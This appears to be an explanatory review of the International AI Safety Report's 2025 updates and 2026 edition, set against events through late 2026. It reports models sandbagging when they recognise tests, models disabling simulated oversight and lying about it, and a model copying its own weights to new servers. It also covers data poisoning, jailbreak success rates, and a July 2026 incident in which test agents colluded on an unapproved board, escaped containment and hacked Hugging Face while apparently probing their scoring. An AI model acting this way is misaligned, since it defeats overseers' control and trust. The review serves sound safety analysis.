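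These are 2025 figures, but newer models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee.

Studies of programmers who used AI gave conflicting results. In experiments at several large companies, developers with tools that suggest code completed 26% more tasks, which means they spent about 21% less time on each if they worked the same hours as before. The less experienced developers gained most. In a smaller controlled study, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI.

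They don't contradict each other, though. The 16 developers worked on large, complex projects they already knew well, where writing the code themselves may have been quicker than directing an AI and checking its work. The sample was also small.

Either figure goes out of date quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't settle the older dispute, but it suggests that a productivity estimate for one model may not apply to the next.

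### Precautions against biological misuse

Evidence on biological risk had grown since January. In one study, language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Researchers still disagreed about whether AI would substantially help a realistic attacker, and many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication.

Anthropic and OpenAI released models with extra safeguards without having established that the models needed them. Anthropic could not rule out that more testing would show Claude 4 Opus had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear capabilities. It therefore released the model with the protections that the threshold requires, including tighter security against theft of the model and restrictions aimed at weapons development. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5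 and ChatGPT Agent because it could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons.

Google DeepMind added safeguards because it judged that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had enough technical knowledge to count as an "early warning sign". This was a more definite finding than the other two companies had. The second update blurs this difference by stating that all three acted because they could not rule out misuse.

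Anthropic and OpenAI's reasoning is one answer to the evidence dilemma. Companies normally add protections once tests show a danger, but these two added them because tests had failed to show that their models were safe. This reasoning is easier to justify for adding a safeguard than for withholding a model. The companies also set the thresholds and ran the tests themselves, so the public still depended on their judgement.

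### Models that behave differently when tested

A small number of studies had found that some models could recognise when they were being tested and change their behaviour. Some responded in ways that could mislead evaluators, such as performing below their real ability.

The January edition had already warned that tests cover only a few of the situations a model will encounter. This finding adds a problem that more test questions would not solve, because a model may behave differently in a test than it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues stressed that the evidence came mainly from laboratory settings and that its implications for real use were very uncertain. Other research had found that models were not yet good enough at such deception to cause harm in use. The press release left out these caveats and said that models were "increasingly likely" to show awareness of being tested.

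Developers can look for such behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. If developers also use it to train the model, the model may learn to leave out suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted result.

### Layered safeguards

No single safeguard works reliably, so developers combine several. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, called this "defence-in-depth" and described three technical layers:

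- Training: developers remove harmful material from the training data and teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- Deployment: filters check requests and answers, and some products make the user approve an agent's plan before it acts.
- Monitoring after release: watermarks and similar tools help people trace AI-generated content and work out which model was involved in an incident.

Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous request in ten. If the layers fail independently, only one request in a thousand gets past all three. Real failures are less independent, because a skilled attacker can plan for every layer. Researchers had shown that even systems with several layers were vulnerable.

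According to developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attacks had become slightly less successful over time, but sophisticated attackers still got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a safeguard that stopped about 93% of individual attempts would still fail that often.

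Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data. Researchers found that as few as 250 malicious documents could implant unwanted behaviour, regardless of the model's size. Leading developers train on so much text that they cannot be sure of finding so few malicious documents.

Open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the gap had narrowed. Anyone can run their own copy of an open-weight model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so safety depends largely on protections built in during training, but a little further training could undo many of these. Removing dangerous subjects from the initial training data looked more robust, though it seemed to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

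### Company and government frameworks

A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a company's published plan for managing the dangers of its most capable models. It typically describes how the company will test for dangerous capabilities, which levels of capability will trigger stronger protections, how it will prevent theft of the model, and what other measures it may take, up to pausing development. Most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and AI that acts on its own.

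By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a frontier AI safety framework, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

The second update's main criticism is that the risk thresholds in these plans are often implicit. A company may promise tighter security once a model reaches a certain capability level, without stating how much harm the company expects at that level or how much it would accept. Outsiders then cannot judge whether the added security is enough. Many of the promises are also voluntary, and companies had a mixed record of keeping earlier ones. One study found that they had done the most to keep their commitments on marking AI-generated content and the least on securing their models against theft.

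Some developers had begun to use "safety cases", which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably. The practice comes from aviation and nuclear engineering, and experts disagreed about whether it suits general-purpose AI.

The update also surveys frameworks written by governments: China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework of the G7 and OECD. All three emphasise transparency, model testing and incident reporting. Most such frameworks dated from 2025, so it was too early to know whether they worked.

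### Changes to the January findings

| January 2025 finding | Evidence in the updates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs drive most progress | Many of the biggest gains came from later training and inference scaling | Revised by the first |
| AI may help with biological weapons | Expert-level laboratory advice; three companies added safeguards | Strengthened by the first |
| AI can do simple and moderately complex hacking tasks | AI competed with top human teams, but still needed human guidance for a full attack | Strengthened by the first |
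| Effects on jobs are uncertain | Little overall change; possible losses among young workers in some occupations | Largely unchanged |
| Tests before release are unreliable | Some models can recognise tests | Strengthened by the first |
| No method reliably prevents unsafe outputs | Attacks succeeded slightly less often, but still about half the time in ten tries | Strengthened by the second |
| Developers cannot recall open-weight models | These models trailed the best by less than a year | Strengthened by the second |
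| Risk management is immature | More company and government frameworks, with unknown effects | Partly revised by the second |

The first update also discussed AI companions, which are chatbots designed for continuing personal relationships and were missing from January's list of risks. Some services reported tens of millions of active users. Researchers had found possible benefits for lonely or depressed people, but also signs of emotional dependence and reported cases of self-harm.

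Neither update reassessed the January findings on bias, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration or the global divide in AI research. This omission is not evidence that these risks had stayed the same, because the updates were meant to cover only a few subjects.

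## What did the 2026 edition conclude, and how does it compare with later events?

The second full edition, published on 3 February 2026, concluded that general-purpose AI was improving quickly but unevenly, that evidence of real harm was growing, and that no combination of safeguards was fully reliable. It draws on evidence published before December 2025. By the end of November 2026, AI had surpassed the edition's mathematics forecasts more than three years early, and AI agents had carried out a kind of cyberattack that nobody had reported when the edition was finished. The findings on jobs and on the limits of safety tests have held up better.

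### A narrower scope

The 2026 edition has no sections on the subjects that the key updates skipped, such as bias and copyright, and it also drops the section on privacy.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage | A section on each | No sections |
| Market concentration, global research divide | A section on each | No sections |
| Human autonomy | No section | New section under systemic risks |
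| Open-weight models | Under risks | Under risk management |
| Societal resilience | No section | New section under risk management |

Bengio and colleagues explain that they wanted to focus on emerging risks and complement broader assessments, such as the UN scientific panel's. They refer to the declaration that countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, which described misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as dangers of the most advanced AI, and mentioned fairness, accountability and privacy as wider concerns.

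The boundary isn't clear-cut. The edition covers emotional dependence on chatbots, although people can become dependent on one that is far from the most advanced. Bias affects even the best models. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia, and the edition now treats this gap as a limit on what AI can do. It also treats energy use as a possible constraint on AI progress, where previously it was treated as a cause of environmental damage.

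Pouget and colleagues complained in 2024 that the interim report left out AI that already had large effects on societies. The 2026 edition's narrower scope is open to the same complaint. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, ties AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and calls for fair access to computing power and data. The 2025 section on the global research divide, which dealt with unequal access, was among those the writers dropped.

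The UK government planned to showcase the edition at India's AI Impact Summit, scheduled for 16–20 February 2026 in New Delhi. A PR Newswire release said the findings would inform discussions there, and Vaishnaw recommended the edition to countries working on national AI strategies.

### Findings on the main risks

The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites 1,451 references over 220 pages, but the evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. It is strong for cyberattacks, where criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. It was unclear whether AI had made attacks more frequent, because better detection would also raise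 the number recorded.

According to the executive summary, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" during a competition. The full chapter explains that the organisers had put those vulnerabilities there, so the score doesn't mean that AI can find three-quarters of all the flaws in ordinary programs. Results also varied widely between contests. One system placed in the top 3% in a hacking competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

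The main new evidence on biological weapons was a trial published by Anthropic. People with access to a model without the relevant safeguards did substantially better on tasks that stand in for weapons development than people with only the internet. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. Treaties and security laws restrict more realistic studies, so it is still unclear how much AI would help someone build an actual weapon. One review also judged that 23% of the best-performing specialised biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

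Evidence that AI can manipulate people was clearer in the laboratory than in ordinary life. In an experiment with almost 77,000 people, conversations with AI moved their stated opinions on policy by 12 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute added about 1.8 points. Outside the laboratory, however, propagandists must first find an audience, and companies that investigated AI-powered influence campaigns found little sign that people had shared the material widely.

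The 2026 edition concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. It counts a scenario as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. To cause one, a system would need the ability and the tendency to undermine control, and a setting that gave it enough access to do damage. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then gave false answers about it. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and parameters to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and they lost track of long tasks.

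National studies of Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment. Several other studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations kept or gained jobs. One possible reason, from research on automation, is that the effect depends on which parts of a job AI takes over. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the rest, so employment grows and wages fall. If it takes over the simple parts, the remaining work demands more skill, so wages rise and there are fewer jobs. Automating simple work would harm beginners most, which fits the figures for young workers but doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

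The 2026 edition defines human autonomy as people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. After three months of working with AI, doctors in one clinical study were about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, and that 0.07% showed signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that is roughly a million and 490,000 people respectively. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since some people in any group that large would be in crisis anyway.

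All these judgements are limited by what the report calls the "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the real world. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at those scores could have missed the problem.

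### Four scenarios for 2030

The January 2025 edition said only that progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. For the 2026 edition, the OECD described in more detail what AI might be like in 2030 and how it could develop to that point.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Possible cause | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some hours-long tasks quickly, but needs a lot of help and still invents facts | Bigger training runs stop paying off, or investment drops | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
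| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its errors | Existing methods bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Compute, data and algorithms keep improving | The steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | AI contributes more and more to AI research | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

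The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible, and Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts on which was most likely. The scenarios are more useful than the 2025 wording because a government can check which one events resemble. But they don't include probabilities, so a government can't use them to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

One of the edition's numerical forecasts concerns whether AI could speed up AI research enough to fit six years of progress into two. Forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong prediction records) gave it 8%. These figures appear to come from a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey had only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, so one or two different participants could have changed either median.

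### Checking the projections

The 2026 edition gives two figures for how much training compute could grow by 2030: 125-fold in a summary box and roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. Both are consistent with fivefold annual growth, the first over three years (5³ = 125) and the second over five (5⁵ = 3,125). The larger figure is the right one for growth between 2025 and 2030. The figure in the summary box is about 25 times smaller, and the box doesn't explain the shorter period.

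A supplement adds a third figure, saying that existing trends imply a 10,000-fold increase in compute between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of 2030. Fivefold annual growth over those seven years would give an increase of about 78,000-fold. The 10,000-fold figure matches the 2025 edition's estimate of fourfold annual growth, so it may be left over from before the rate was updated. These differences don't affect the report's main point that rapid growth in compute looked technically feasible until about 2030.

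The projection for longer tasks is more consistent. By late 2025, AI systems could complete software tasks that take people about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate. This "80% time horizon" had doubled about every seven months. If it stood at 30 minutes at the end of 2025 and kept doubling at that rate, it would reach:

- 5.4 hours at the end of 2027, after 24 months and 3.4 doublings
- 58 hours at the start of 2030, or about seven working days
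- 190 hours at the end of 2030, or nearly five working weeks

Bengio and colleagues projected that the length of task AI can complete with an 80% success rate would reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, which is about right for the start of that year. They warned that an 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses, and that the test tasks leave out common difficulties such as incomplete information and coordination with other people.

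The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. On the seven-month trend, that would happen sooner, in the spring of 2028.

### Mathematics and longer projects in 2026

Progress was faster than both the trend and the experts' forecasts. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026. On the seven-month trend, it would have grown from 30 minutes at the end of 2025 to three hours in mid-2027. One measurement can't establish a new growth rate, but a gap of more than a year is hard to attribute to rounding.

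The mathematics forecasts were less accurate. Experts had given even odds that models would reach 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. According to Todd, models scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The two sets of figures may not cover the same problems. The experts forecast scores on undergraduate-level problems, while Todd refers simply to FrontierMath, which also includes graduate and research problems. Models would have beaten the forecast in either case. The edition describes about a quarter of the test as being at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the easiest of its three levels. If models scored 94% on the whole test and all their failures fell in that quarter, they would still have solved about 76% of those problems. If the 94% covers only the easier problems, it is directly comparable with the forecast and exceeds it.

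The edition also listed tasks that, by wide agreement, AI could not do, including solving maths problems that require novel insight. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This item is now out of date, because problems that mathematicians had long failed to solve are a fair test of novel insight.

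Few experts had expected this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

The list also included carrying out multi-day projects independently. That limitation still applies to much professional work, especially where it needs judgement, but no longer to all well-specified programming. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, or a day and a half of work, and its tests can't measure how many days the newest models could manage. But models are estimated to succeed only half the time on tasks of that length, which is not enough for someone who wants to hand over a project and leave.

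The "progress stalls" scenario, in which existing methods hit fundamental limits after 2025, now looks much less plausible because they did not hit such limits in 2026. Progress could still slow before 2030.

### The July 2026 incident and loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700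 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

This resembles loss of control in the ordinary sense, because the agents acted against their developer's intentions and outside the environment meant to contain them. But under the edition's definition, it would count only if regaining control had been extremely costly or impossible. Hugging Face detected the attack, OpenAI identified its own agents within days, and METR studied their reasoning the following month. So the incident doesn't contradict the edition's conclusion that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. That conclusion also concerned older systems than the ones OpenAI was testing in July.

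The incident does supersede much of the evidence behind that conclusion. The 2026 edition said that no one had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack, that agents could not sustain long, multi-stage operations, and that collusion between agents was a concern with little real-world evidence. All three statements were out of date within six months of publication. The incident also showed a tendency to act against people's intentions and a way around access restrictions, so the edition's case now depends more on AI's limited ability.

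*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents, too, had reached the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent similar incidents.

### Findings that have held up

The July incident supports the edition's warnings about testing. Bengio and colleagues had noted that models increasingly found loopholes in evaluations, and METR's account of the agents' motive fits this. Bengio and colleagues also warned that outsiders know little about the systems companies use internally. OpenAI's agents were running inside the company when they attacked Hugging Face, so safeguards that apply only when a model goes on sale would not have helped.

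The jobs finding has also held up. According to Todd, AI still had no large effects on employment or economic output by October 2026, even though it had improved faster than almost everyone expected. This fits the edition's observation that businesses often take years to adopt what AI can already do. National totals are a weaker test of the finding about young workers, because they can stay steady even if early-career workers do worse.
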